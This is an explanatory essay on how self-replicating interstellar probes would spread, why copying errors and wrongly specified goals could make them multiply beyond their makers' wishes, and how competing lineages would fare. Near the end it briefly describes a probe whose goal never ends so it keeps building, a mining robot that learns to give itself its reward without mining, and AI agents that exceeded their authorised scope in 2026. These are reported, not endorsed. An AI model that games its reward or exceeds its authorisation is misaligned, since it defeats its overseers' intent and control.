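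Say that a probe travels a distance d at speed v, then spends a replication time T building copies before they leave for the next stars. Each step outward covers d and takes d/v years of travel plus T years of building, so

front speed = d ÷ (d/v + T)

If the stars are 5 light years apart and the probes travel at 0.1c, a tenth of the speed of light, each hop takes 50 years. If the probes then take 500 years to replicate at each star, the front of the expansion advances 5 light years every 550 years, or about 0.009c. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 20,000 hops and 11 million years. Cutting the replication time to 50 years raises the front's speed to 0.05c and shortens the crossing to 2 million years, at the same probe speed.

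*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula for settlements that spread from star to star. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes, and its implications for the Fermi paradox* (Barlow, 2012) applies the formula to probes that travel at only 0.01c but can cover up to 100 light years in one hop. These probes stop so rarely that a replication time of 1,000 years barely slows them.

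| Probe speed | Hop (light years) | Replication time | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 5 | 50 years | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 0.1c | 5 | 500 years | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 0.1c | 5 | 1,000 years (Freitas's figure) | 0.005c | 21 million years |
| 0.01c | 100 | 1,000 years (Barlow's case) | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 100 km/s | 5 | 500 years | 0.0003c | 310 million years |
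| 30 km/s | 5 | 500 years | 0.0001c | 1 billion years |

Replication time matters most when the probes are fast and the hops are short. Without a factory, Freitas's seed would need 390,000 years to replicate, so crossing the galaxy in 5-light-year hops at 0.1c would take nearly 8 billion years, most of the age of the galaxy. For slow probes, travel takes much longer. A 5-light-year hop at 30 kilometres per second takes 50,000 years, so a replication time of 500 years would add only 1%.

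The formula slightly overstates how fast the probes spread, because it assumes that the next star always lies straight ahead at the probe's maximum range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also work out the case where the next star could lie anywhere within range. In that case, if building is quick compared with travel, the effective length of each hop is about two-thirds of the maximum.

The same calculation gives Hart's 650,000 years when v is 0.1c, T is zero and the distance is 65,000 light years. If his colonists paused at each star for as long as they had just travelled, the figure would double to 1.3 million years.

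According to Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, Tipler estimated that self-reproducing probes would take 4 million to 300 million years to fill the galaxy, depending on their speed. To cross it in 4 million years, the expanding front of probes would have to average 0.025c. Probes making 5-light-year hops at 0.1c could reach that average if they took 150 years to replicate at each stop, which is far faster than Freitas thought possible.

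The upper figure is less certain, because Drake and Tipler gave different speeds for Tipler's slow probes in their *Physics Today* letters. Drake gave 100 kilometres per second, at which travelling 100,000 light years takes about 300 million years. Tipler gave 30, at which it takes about a billion. Drake's speed therefore fits the upper figure, and it roughly matches the three ten-thousandths of the speed of light in Tipler's longer paper. The discrepancy barely affects Tipler's argument, since even a billion years is no more than a tenth of the age of the galaxy.

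All these times are for visiting, the mildest degree of takeover.

### Why the doubling slows down

Counting doublings alone underestimates how long the probes would take to fill the galaxy, because it ignores the distances they must travel. If their number doubled every 550 years, the 37 doublings needed for 100 billion probes would take only about 20,000 years. In that time, the front in the first example moves just 185 light years. At the density of stars near the Sun, there are roughly 60,000 stars within that distance, so nearly all the new probes would have no unvisited star to go to.

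After 11 generations, or about 6,000 years, the probes would outnumber the stars within reach. There would be 2,048 probes within a sphere 55 light years in radius, which contains about 1,600 stars. From then on, the number of stars within reach limits how fast the probes can multiply. That number grows with the cube of time while the front is a sphere, but only with the square once the front spans the thickness of the galaxy's disc. Barlow puts this change at about 100,000 years for a front moving at 0.01c through a disc 1,000 light years thick.

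Sagan and Newman's warning depended on unlimited doubling. They calculated that self-reproducing probes would turn the entire mass of the galaxy into more probes in about 2 million years. The total mass of probes, starting from one of 1,000 tonnes, would have to double about 120 times, so each doubling could take as long as 17,000 years. But probes can't dismantle a star system they haven't reached, and in 2 million years a front of Tipler's slow probes would advance only 200 light years at 30 kilometres per second, or 670 at 100. Even a sphere with a radius of 670 light years contains at most about 3 million stars, or one in every 30,000 in the galaxy.

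A faster front could cross the galaxy in 2 million years, as the table shows, so the figure is physically possible. But it has to be calculated from travel times, because the number of doublings alone doesn't determine it.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes a version of this limit that McInnes worked out for an expanding civilisation in 2002. Suppose that a population grows by 1 per cent a year and spreads out so that it never becomes more crowded. The volume it occupies must also grow by 1 per cent a year, so the radius must grow by about a third of 1 per cent. At a radius of 300 light years, that means one light year every year, so the edge must move at the speed of light. If the population keeps growing at the same rate beyond that point, it must become more crowded.

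McInnes called this boundary the "light cage". Starting from a sphere the size of the Earth, the population reaches it after 8,000 years. Wiley repeated the calculation with a more realistic top speed of 0.05c and found that the cage shrinks to 15 light years, which the population reaches after 7,000 years. McInnes expected a society that reached the cage to collapse. Machines could instead stop copying themselves, but no population of replicators can keep growing exponentially once its front has reached top speed.

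Doubling is still a fair model over short distances, while material lasts. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, considers probes about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in radius that collect hydrogen as they fly through a dense interstellar cloud. Travelling at 0.01c, they double about every 6 years. A hundred probes would become roughly 6 × 10³³ after 650 years and a few light years of travel, but their combined mass would be only that of a comet several kilometres across.

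In Osmanov's formula, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the density of the gas. He assumes 10,000 atoms per cubic centimetre. At one atom per cubic centimetre, the same probe would take 62,000 years to double, so the rapid growth would end at the edge of the cloud. Osmanov also gives the probes the density of graphene, a form of carbon, but doesn't explain how they would make solid machinery from hydrogen.

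Growth can therefore be exponential within one star system or cloud, while the speed of travel limits it across the galaxy. Probes with a total mass of 1,000 tonnes that double every 500 years would need about 62 doublings, or 31,000 years, to reach the mass of the Earth. In that time, a front moving at 0.009c would advance only about 280 light years. If copying never stopped, and energy and scarce elements never ran out, the probes could consume planets not far behind the front and finish consuming the galaxy soon after crossing it. Those are large assumptions, especially the one about scarce elements.

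### Simulated fleets

Real stars are scattered unevenly, and a probe has to choose which one to visit next. Several researchers have simulated that choice, starting with probes that can't copy themselves.

Bjørk's 2007 simulation used large "host" probes carrying smaller subprobes, all travelling at 0.1c. A host parks in a region of 40,000 stars and releases its subprobes, each of which keeps flying to the nearest unexplored star. The subprobes pass each star without stopping, because braking and accelerating again would at least halve the number of stars they visit in a given time. Once they have explored the whole region, they return to the host and it moves on.

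Bjørk considered only the belt of the galaxy thought most suitable for life, which contains about 260,000 such regions. Eight hosts with eight subprobes each, flying past each star only once, took 292 million years to explore 10,000 regions, or about 4 per cent. With 200 hosts, this took 15.2 million years. Bjørk called exploration by probes "horribly slow" and suggested that aliens may not have had time to find us, but accepted that self-reproducing probes would be much faster.

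Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, kept this scheme but planned the subprobes' routes better, which saved about 10 per cent of the time. They simulated 50 million years and found that the explored area grew in a straight line, as one would expect when a fixed number of craft work at a fixed speed. Projecting the line forward, they estimated how long it would take to explore a quarter of the belt:

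| Hosts | Subprobes per host | Time to explore a quarter of the belt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 11.8 billion years |
| 8 | 8 | 3.1 billion years |
| 32 | 32 | 221 million years |
| 64 | 64 | 68 million years |

They also estimated that 256 hosts with 256 subprobes each could explore the whole belt in about 40 to 60 million years, which is well within Tipler's range. These probes can't reproduce, so they can't start a runaway lineage. A cautious civilisation might prefer such a fleet, but it would have to build more than 65,000 subprobes itself, and they would have to keep working for tens of millions of years.

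A second group of simulations modelled slingshot manoeuvres, which spacecraft already use around planets. A probe swings close to a star and leaves in a new direction. Its speed relative to the star is the same as before, but the star is moving around the galaxy, so the probe can gain speed from the star's motion without burning fuel.

*The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching, 2012) simulates a single probe visiting a million stars, starting at about 9 kilometres per second. Under its own power, the probe took 45 billion years to visit them all, longer than the age of the universe. With gravitational slingshots around the stars, it took 400 million years. Slingshots add little speed beyond about 0.01c, because a faster probe passes each star too quickly for gravity to bend its path much. They would therefore not help probes that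 already travel at 0.1c.

*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) then allowed the probes to reproduce. Each probe gathers gas on the way and releases a finished copy when it arrives, so replication adds no time (T = 0). The model assumes that copies are always perfect and that all probes share their destinations instantly. A single powered probe took about 10 billion years to explore a box of 200,000 stars, while a self-reproducing fleet took 5 to 10 million years. With slingshots, reproduction cut the time from about 100 million years to about a million.

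The last few stars took surprisingly long to visit. In the powered case, visiting the final 1 per cent added about 40 per cent to the total time. With slingshots, visiting every star took nearly three times as long as visiting 99 per cent of them. This happened because the first probe to become free could claim any remaining star. A distant probe often claimed one just before a much closer probe finished its trip, and the closer probe then couldn't take it. Better coordination should fix this, although signals between real probes would take years to arrive.

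Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated to the whole galaxy and got about 100 million years for powered probes and 10 million years for probes using slingshots. The first figure can't be right, because the galaxy is 100,000 light years across and a probe moving at 9 kilometres per second would travel only 3,000 light years in that time. Crossing the galaxy would take it more than 3 billion years. They scaled up the number of stars without checking the result against the distance. They also assumed a density of stars about 12 times Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' figure for the Sun's neighbourhood. The slingshot estimate is just possible if the probes travel at 0.01c for almost the whole journey.

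Nicholson and Forgan also misquoted Cotta and Morales's two slowest results, giving them as 12 million and 3 million years instead of 12 billion and 3 billion. The mistake makes ordinary probes look a thousand times faster than they were in the simulation, so the advantage of copying looks much smaller.

### Colonies that stop expanding

The models so far assume that every probe carries on to the next star. In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) asked what happens if some colonies go no further. He used percolation theory, the mathematics of whether a fluid can seep through a porous material along a connected path to the other side. His model is about occupying the galaxy, since his colonies stay where they settle.

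As Wiley describes the model, every new colony is permanently one of two types. With probability P it settles all the vacant sites next to it, and otherwise it never sends out settlers. Landis set P at one-third and argued that a colony would have about five neighbours within reach, though his worked example used a cubic grid, where each site has six.

If P is below a critical value, the expansion always ends, because non-colonising colonies eventually surround all the others. If P is above that value, the expansion can go on forever, but it leaves some pockets uncolonised because all the colonies around them are non-colonising. The Earth could be in one of those pockets even if colonies fill most of the galaxy.

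Wiley objected that the shells last only if colonies never die and never change type. He ran the model again with P still at one-third but gave each colony a limited lifetime. When a colony in the shell died, its site became vacant, and the colonising colonies trapped inside could expand through the gap. In another version, each colony had a 1 per cent chance of changing type at every step, so a colony in the shell could start expanding again. Both versions filled the space that the original model had left empty. However, Wiley found that if colonies die too quickly, the whole civilisation disappears before it has spread everywhere.

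This is a strong objection to permanent shells, because a single change of policy in millions of years is enough to break one. Barlow adds that Landis's model fits directed probes poorly. Each factory could launch far more than five probes, and factories in radio contact would notice an unexplored region and send more. The model also assumes that nobody else can settle a site occupied by a non-colonising colony. A broken-down factory wouldn't stop a neighbouring one from sending a replacement, so for probes the shells would need a stronger cause, such as an instruction to stop.

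### Moving stars and uneven settlement

Stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, or one light year every 10,000 years, but Landis and Wiley both modelled stars as stationary. This motion has little effect on fast probes, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues showed that it can determine whether slow or short-range probes spread at all.

If the stars were fixed, whether a settlement front stalled would depend on η = fρd³, where ρ is the number of star systems per cubic light year, f is the fraction of them that settlers can use, and d is the greatest distance a probe can travel. η is roughly the number of usable systems within range. When it is above about 0.88, nearly all usable systems belong to one connected network, and a civilisation starting anywhere in it can reach the rest. Well below that, the network breaks up into small, separate groups.

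At the density of stars near the Sun, the threshold corresponds to a range of about 7.3 light years if every system is usable. The 5-light-year hops in the first example must therefore be an average, because probes that could never travel further than 5 light years would soon run out of reachable stars.

Because stars move, a probe in an isolated group of stars only has to wait for another star to come within reach. On Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' figures, a new star would come within 5 light years of it about every 55,000 years. Stars also carry their settlements with them. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second, which would spread settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years, the same as Tipler's upper figure, however slow the probes were. This is a rough estimate, because it treats stars as moving in straight lines when they orbit the centre of the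 galaxy, but 300 million years is a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

The team tested the formulas by simulating boxes of 10,000 usable systems, with probes travelling at between 0.001c and 0.1c. The speed of the front matched the predictions fairly well. Behind it, the settled fraction grew almost exponentially at first and then levelled off as unsettled systems became scarce. The galaxy would remain unfilled after 10 billion years only if each settled system took more than 270 million years to settle another.

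These results describe how probes first occupy a region, but the region may not stay occupied. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues gave settlements an average lifetime, counting one as dead once it could no longer launch probes. In the long run, new settlements balance deaths, and the settled fraction of usable systems is 1 minus the ratio of the average time between launches to the average lifetime. If the average lifetime is twice the average time between launches, half the usable systems are empty at any moment.

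The formula predicts that settlements will all disappear if they die sooner than they can found new ones, but in some simulations they survived. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average and needed about 210,000 to found another, yet clusters survived where usable systems happened to lie close together. When a settlement died, a neighbour resettled its system. Large empty regions separated these clusters. In a run with a few such clusters, a given system had about an 89 per cent chance of going at least a million years without being settled.

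The galaxy could therefore have long-lasting gaps even after the front had crossed it, without the permanent refusal to expand that Landis's model needed. But these gaps depend on settlements dying out about as fast as they spread, or faster. Probe factories might leave far fewer gaps. If usable systems were always within reach, and a factory lasted a million years and founded another every 500 years, the same formula would leave only one system in 2,000 empty.

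## What could make the probes spread against their makers' wishes?

Probes could multiply far beyond what their makers wanted in four ways:

- Somebody releases them on purpose. One government, company or person might build probes to multiply without restraint, against the wishes of everyone else in the same civilisation.
- The design has no limit on copying. The makers want a survey of other stars, but nothing in the instructions tells a probe when to stop.
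- The goal is wrong. The makers write down a goal that differs from what they really want, and every copy carries it faithfully.
- The probes mutate. The instructions were sound at launch, but a copying error or later damage changed them.

Most of the debate since the 1980s has been about mutation, which is the only one of the four that better copying can prevent.

### The case for never building them

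Mutation was central to Sagan and Newman's 1983 reply to Tipler. In Wiley's summary, they feared that mutated probes might destroy their makers' world, or exceed any reasonable limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. They therefore expected every wise civilisation to refrain from building any.

According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler had. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) gives their result as about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, which would then start to cannibalise one another. That number can't refer to probes like Tipler's, because even if they used up the whole mass of the galaxy, each would weigh a few hundredths of a gram.

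Travel times would delay the danger more than Sagan and Newman thought, but they don't remove it. The restraint is harder to believe in, because every civilisation, and every group within one that could afford a launch, would have to show it. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, at least for civilised society, yet people built tens of thousands of them.

Benford had raised the danger a year earlier, in the exchange of letters that Preuss and Bolin opened. He wrote that no template can guarantee a faithful copy, and that cosmic rays, the fast particles that fill interstellar space, would steadily alter the machines' "genetic" instructions. This might change the machines' motives. They might compete with their makers for raw materials if the makers tried to settle other systems, or one might come home with "a suicidal plan to destroy the biosphere".

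He gave no probabilities, and some of his examples are much less likely than others. A cosmic ray flips a bit or knocks an atom out of place, and nearly all such damage either does nothing or breaks something. A probe would come home and attack only if many changes happened to fit together while its engines and factories kept working.

Losing a limit on copying is much easier. A rule about when to stop would be part of von Neumann's D, the equipment that plays no part in reproduction, so a probe with an altered rule could still reproduce. Suppose a probe is programmed to make ten copies and stores that number in binary. One flipped bit can add 1,024, and the probe will then make 1,034 copies.

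### Checks on the offspring

According to Wiley, Tipler had already conceded, in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking, that probes might mutate. Tipler argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build in restrictions so deep that no altered copy would ever function.

Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a long text by a fixed rule, so that almost any change to the text changes the number. A new probe would calculate the checksum of its own description before starting up, and would stay inert if the result didn't match. With a 64-bit checksum, a random change has about one chance in 18 billion billion of going undetected.

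The weak point is the checker, the device that compares the numbers. If damage disables it, the probe still works, and its descendants may inherit the fault. The fault has no obvious effect until a later copy contains a second error, which the disabled checker fails to catch. Several independent checkers would make this much less likely.

Wiley also replies that Sagan and Newman underrated the probes. He calls it "biological bias" to assume that machines must lack the intellect of living beings. He argues that a probe at least as intelligent as a person should easily recognise severely and harmfully abnormal offspring. In his view, Sagan and Newman imagined a civilisation slightly ahead of ours recklessly adding self-replication to a simple spacecraft, while Tipler's side imagined a brilliant machine built by a far more advanced civilisation.

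An intelligent probe would probably catch a serious defect in a copy it made. But if its own goal had changed, it would have no reason to object to the same goal in its offspring. Intelligent probes could also miss a slow drift over many generations if each compared its copies only with itself. Comparing every copy with the original instructions would solve both problems, but a checksum can do that without any intelligence.

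Intelligent probes could also change without a copying error, because a machine that learns from experience may revise its aims and pass them on. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) propose to prevent this in a self-replicating machine they are developing for the Moon by fixing the weights of its neural networks, the numbers that store what a network has learned, so that it couldn't learn while working. That may suit a mine on the Moon, where engineers can help by radio, but a probe that has to adapt its factory to an unfamiliar asteroid would need some of the flexibility that fixed weights take away.

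### How faithful would the copying have to be?

Suppose that a probe's description is L bits long, and that each bit has a probability p of coming out wrong in any one copy. The copying fidelity, the probability that a copy carries the same instructions as its parent, is then

(1 − p)^L ≈ e^(−pL)

and a line of n copies, each made from the one before, stays perfect throughout with probability e^(−npL).

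Suppose a probe's instructions are 10¹² bits long, about a ninth of Freitas's estimate, and are copied with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, roughly the rate of unrecoverable read errors that manufacturers quote for good hard drives. On average, one copy in 1,000 would then contain an error. A line of probes crossing the galaxy in 5-light-year hops would take 20,000 generations, and the chance that all 20,000 copies are perfect is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Practically every probe on the far side of the galaxy would carry altered instructions, with about 20 errors each.

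At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, 99.98 per cent of such lines stay intact. But filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, and about 1,000 of those would still introduce an error.

| Error rate per bit | Share of copies with a new error | Chance that a line of 20,000 stays perfect | New errors among 10¹¹ copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 100 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 98% | 100,000 |
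| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 100 million | 99.98% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵, with three-way voting | 3 in 10¹⁸ | almost certain | 0.0000003 |

The last row doesn't need better memory. The probe stores its description three times and settles each bit by majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three stores have the same bit wrong, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With p at 10⁻¹⁵, that is 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The chance of even one altered copy in the galaxy falls to about 3 in 10 million. This requires three times the memory and a little computing.

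Adding stores reduces errors much faster than it increases the energy needed. With five stores instead of three, the error rate drops to about 10p³, or 10⁻⁴⁴. In the same exchange of letters as Benford's, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that infallible self-repair would take infinite energy, but even if that is true, it matters little here.

Error-correcting codes can give similar protection with less memory. They turn a message into a longer set of blocks, from which a computer can recover the original even if some blocks are corrupt. *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that a deep enough code would probably prevent any error before the end of the universe. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery also relies on such codes to stop machines from diverging as they multiply.

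The voting formula holds only if errors in the three stores are independent. A burst of radiation, a bad batch of memory or a bug in the vote-counting program could corrupt the same bit in two stores at once. If only one error in a million is shared in this way, the error rate after voting is about 10⁻²¹ instead of 3 × 10⁻³⁰, and about 100 of the 10¹¹ copies would introduce an error. Designers could keep the stores far apart and build each one differently, but they would find it hard to prove that no shared cause remained.

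Few altered copies would become runaways, since most changes do nothing or leave the probe unable to copy itself. Suppose that one random change in a million removes a limit on copying without otherwise harming the probe. A hundred million altered copies would then produce about 100 runaways, while 1,000 altered copies would have about one chance in 1,000 of producing any. Nobody knows the true fraction, because nobody has written a probe's description. It could be very small, since something that can copy itself can't necessarily evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) gives computer viruses as an apparent example of replicators that can't.

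### Is a runaway less likely than a cancer?

Wiley tried to estimate the risk by comparing probes with human cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley argues that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer. He expects engineers to do much better, and Nicholson and Forgan agree that probes should be at least as well protected as living things.

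About two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, so Wiley's comparison would put the risk of runaway probes at about 4 in a million for one mission to the whole galaxy.

One runaway is enough to cause a disaster. The comparison with cancer partly allows for this, because one cancer is enough to make someone a cancer patient. But a cancer normally dies with the patient, whereas a runaway lineage could outlive its makers and spread to places that other civilisations care about. The risk that matters is therefore the total over every mission that anyone launches. Wiley's assumptions about how many societies arise and how often they send probes imply between 10,000 and 100 billion missions over the galaxy's history. If each mission covered the galaxy and had a 4 in a million chance of producing a runaway, there would be a 4 per cent chance of at least one runaway at the low figure and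 about 400,000 runaways at the high one.

Counting copies also ignores how long each line of descent is, which matters if a runaway takes more than one change. Most cancers need several changes in the same line of cells, and a probe with a working checksum would need at least two to start a runaway. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, and the stem cells that renew the lining of the gut divide perhaps a few thousand times in a lifetime. Probe lineages run to about 20,000 generations.

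If a runaway requires two changes, the chance that a line has both grows with the square of its length. A line four times as long is therefore 16 times as risky, and one 400 times as long is 160,000 times as risky, which would more than cancel Wiley's factor of 100,000. The factor of 16 is probably closer to the truth, because many common cancers arise in tissues that stem cells keep renewing.

Shared design faults are a bigger problem for the comparison. Wiley assumes that each copy has its own small chance of going wrong, but a fault in the original design would be in every probe from the start. If the designers have a 1 per cent chance of leaving in a flaw that makes the probes spread out of control, the risk is about 1 per cent whether the fleet has a thousand members or 100 billion. Natural selection tested the body's defences on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years,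 while the first fleet of probes would have no such history.

Wiley's evidence from computers also concerns errors in copying rather than in design. He points out that a computer has to recharge every bit in its memory thousands of times a second, yet uncorrected errors are negligible. But computers also run programs with many mistakes in them, and accurate memory preserves those mistakes.

### Decay without a changed bit

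Machines can also inherit faults when the description is copied correctly. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning about "physical mutation", in which a robot arm with a construction error builds other arms with the same error. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Error-correcting codes can't catch such a fault, because the stored description contains no error.

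Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that faults like these would stop the probes. Kowald, who studies ageing, starts from a problem that biologists worked on in the 1960s and 1970s. Ribosomes build proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If they are accurate enough, the error rate settles at a steady level, as it does in living cells. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe.

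A simple rule shows why there is a threshold. Suppose that the error in a new machine tool is a fresh error, a, plus some multiple, c, of the error in the tool that made it:

new error = a + c × old error

Suppose each generation of probes multiplies the copying error it inherits by c and adds a new error, a, of 1 micrometre. The total error levels off only if c is below 1. If c is 0.5, the error is 1 micrometre in the first generation, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it levels off at 2. If c is 1.1, the error keeps growing and reaches 57 micrometres by the twentieth generation.

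Kowald didn't try to calculate the threshold for probes, since nobody knows enough about how they would work. He used a toy model in which the probes are already below it. Each copy works 5 per cent less well than its parent, so after n generations a probe functions at 0.95ⁿ of the original level. The replication time grows as the probes get worse:

T = 425 ÷ (0.95ⁿ − 0.1) years

The first replication takes 500 years. Once the probes fall to 10 per cent of the original level, they can no longer replicate. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 0.01c, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The expansion stops at about 225 light years, after about 45 generations.

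That limit depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent loss per copy. If each copy lost only 0.01 per cent, the same model would allow about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want to. Greater accuracy takes time, because the factory rejects more parts and has to build more testing equipment. The makers would want results within their own lifetimes, for which he allows a few thousand years, but probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away even without decay. Kowald concludes that the makers would therefore trade some accuracy for faster copying and always end up below the threshold.

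That conclusion doesn't follow. He sketches a curve of replication time against accuracy, but it has no numbers on it, and its shape doesn't show where the threshold lies. A factory like Freitas's would also need high accuracy just to finish its first probe. The seed doubles nearly ten times before it starts building one, so many of its machines may be about ten generations removed from those that landed. If each of those ten generations lost 5 per cent, the factory would be working at 60 per cent of its original level when it began the probe, and the line would be unable to reproduce by the fifth generation of probes.

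The factory can also stop passing errors on, and Ellery suggests doing this with precision measurement and calibration. If a probe sets each new gauge by the wavelength of light instead of copying its parent's gauge, c is close to zero. People have used crude machine tools to make more accurate ones for more than two centuries. Ashworth likewise concludes that probes might spread freely on a galactic scale if conditions were favourable at the start.

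Ageing on the journey is a more serious obstacle, at least for slow probes. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) points out that there is almost no evidence of how machines behave beyond about 50 years, the age of the two Voyager spacecraft. Tipler's slow probes would have to last about 50,000 years between stars. Over time, radiation damages metals, solder joints change, tin grows fine whiskers, and the repair systems age too. Even with heavy losses, the expansion would continue if each factory launched enough probes for more than one, on average, to arrive and replicate.

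If Kowald were right, decay would stop a lineage of probes whether or not it still followed its makers' wishes. But makers who wanted their probes to go far would try hard to eliminate that decay.

### Spread without a copying error

Even if engineers solve all these problems and every probe carries exactly the instructions its makers wrote, the probes could still spread in ways that most or all of the makers' civilisation never wanted.

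Wiley set deliberate release aside because neither Tipler's side nor Sagan and Newman's had it in mind. Ellery suggests a motive for it using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He argues that civilisations that know nothing of each other's behaviour, and play only once, are forced into a "Berserker strategy" of destroying the other. This assumes that an attack has few drawbacks for the attacker. Fear might still persuade somebody to launch a self-reproducing weapon, even though it might mutate and return to its makers, as Benford feared, or fail to distinguish their colonies from the enemy's.

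Through carelessness alone, makers could design probes with no limit on copying. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, expects probes to replicate "ad infinitum" in a colonising wave, and warns that they could do harm as well as good. The makers pay only for the first few probes, so they have no financial reason to stop at any particular number. Even a limit that looks strict may not work. If each probe makes ten copies and then shuts down, the eleventh generation has 100 billion members, with only about 1,600 stars within reach. Limiting the total population would require a different rule from one that limits how many copies each probe makes.

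A wrong goal is harder to spot, because the instructions may look complete. Makers might order a probe to map every object more than a metre across in a star system and to keep the map up to date. Objects keep colliding, so the work would never end. Extra telescopes would make the map more accurate, and extra factories would protect the work against breakdowns. A capable probe would therefore have a reason to keep building, even with no malfunction. Its checksum would match, the three stored copies of its description would be identical, and a parent probe that inspected it would find the same goal as its own.

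Some badly chosen goals would make a probe do less. In a reader's essay posted at Centauri Dreams, David Eubanks imagines an intelligent mining robot that redesigns itself to earn more of an internal reward. Eventually it learns to give itself the reward without mining. Eubanks suspects that very intelligent machines would tend to do this. A probe that did so might stop copying itself, but its makers couldn't count on every badly chosen goal being so harmless. AI developers already face a related problem, as several AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026.

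Better copying makes a wrong goal more dangerous. In Kowald's model, copying errors would keep probes with a wrong goal from getting more than 225 light years from home. If they copied themselves perfectly, they would carry the same goal to the far side of the galaxy.

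## Would a runaway lineage overrun the others, or be held in check?

Suppose one probe in a large fleet carries altered instructions and passes them on to its copies. If the change makes probes launch copies sooner, or helps more of those copies reach new stars, the altered line will take a growing share of the vacant systems at the expansion front. This is natural selection, and it happens whether or not the probes' makers wanted the change.

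### Competition for vacant stars

When probes are fast, shorter stops make a line spread much faster. For example, two lines might both travel at 0.1c in hops of 5 light years, with one staying 50 years at each star and the other 500. Their fronts would advance at 0.05c and about 0.009c. If both started from the same star, after 11,000 years the first would have reached stars 550 light years away, and the second 100.

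The faster lineage also spreads sideways, because it can settle the vacant systems just ahead of its slower neighbours. Starting from a single point on a straight front, it would take over a 10,000-light-year stretch of it in about 100,000 years, while the slow front would advance only about 900 light years.

With slower craft, leaving early hardly helps, because travel takes up nearly all the time. At 30 kilometres per second, cutting the stay in each system from 500 years to 50 makes a lineage spread only 0.9 per cent faster. Selection would then act mainly on cruising speed and on how many probes survive the trip. Launching twenty copies instead of ten lets a lineage claim more of the systems within reach and make up for more losses, though it doesn't shorten each trip.

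Competition at the front does not favour stripping a system bare. A probe that dismantles a moon before launching any copies will have descendants that reach every new system late. A line that has lost a function is more likely to win, such as one that no longer surveys each system and builds only engines and factories. But a line could also launch its first copies early and keep consuming the system afterwards, and competition at the front would not prevent that.

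A variant that appears behind the front is harder to spread because it must cross systems that other probes already occupy. If the faster lineage starts 1,000 light years behind the front and nothing hinders it, it gains on the front at about 0.04c and catches up in 24,000 years. But if the resident probes stop it from mining, and it can't fly more than a few light years at a stretch, it never reaches the front.

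Whether a runaway lineage spreads depends on whether the probes already in each system resist it, since building a probe uses too little of a system's raw material for scarcity to stop it. A fleet that only visits each system and then shuts its factories down leaves a later variant almost everything it needs, but a fleet that occupies systems can keep the variant out.

Where variants appear also depends on the fleet. If factories stop after a fixed number of copies, nearly all copying happens at the front, so nearly all copying errors happen there too. If factories never stop, or radiation damages their instructions later, variants will also appear further back. A fleet that protects its instructions by three-way voting might never produce a variant through independent copying errors, although rival civilisations could still launch competing designs.

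### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) works out where long competition of this kind would lead. He considers "seeds" that land at "oases", such as star systems, grow there and launch more seeds. The first seed to arrive gets the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to a vacant one. He assumes that the colonies have varied aims and act independently, and that the expansion has been under way for a long time. Colonists who delay or don't reproduce end up outnumbered, as Hanson also argued in *The Great Filter*.

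Under these conditions, the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed end up at the leading edge. Suppose each colony there launches N seeds, and on average one in A survives. Each colony then has N/A successors on average. If N/A is above 1, some colonies can launch their seeds earlier, or send them further, and still have a successor. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until N/A falls to 1, when on average only one seed from each colony survives.

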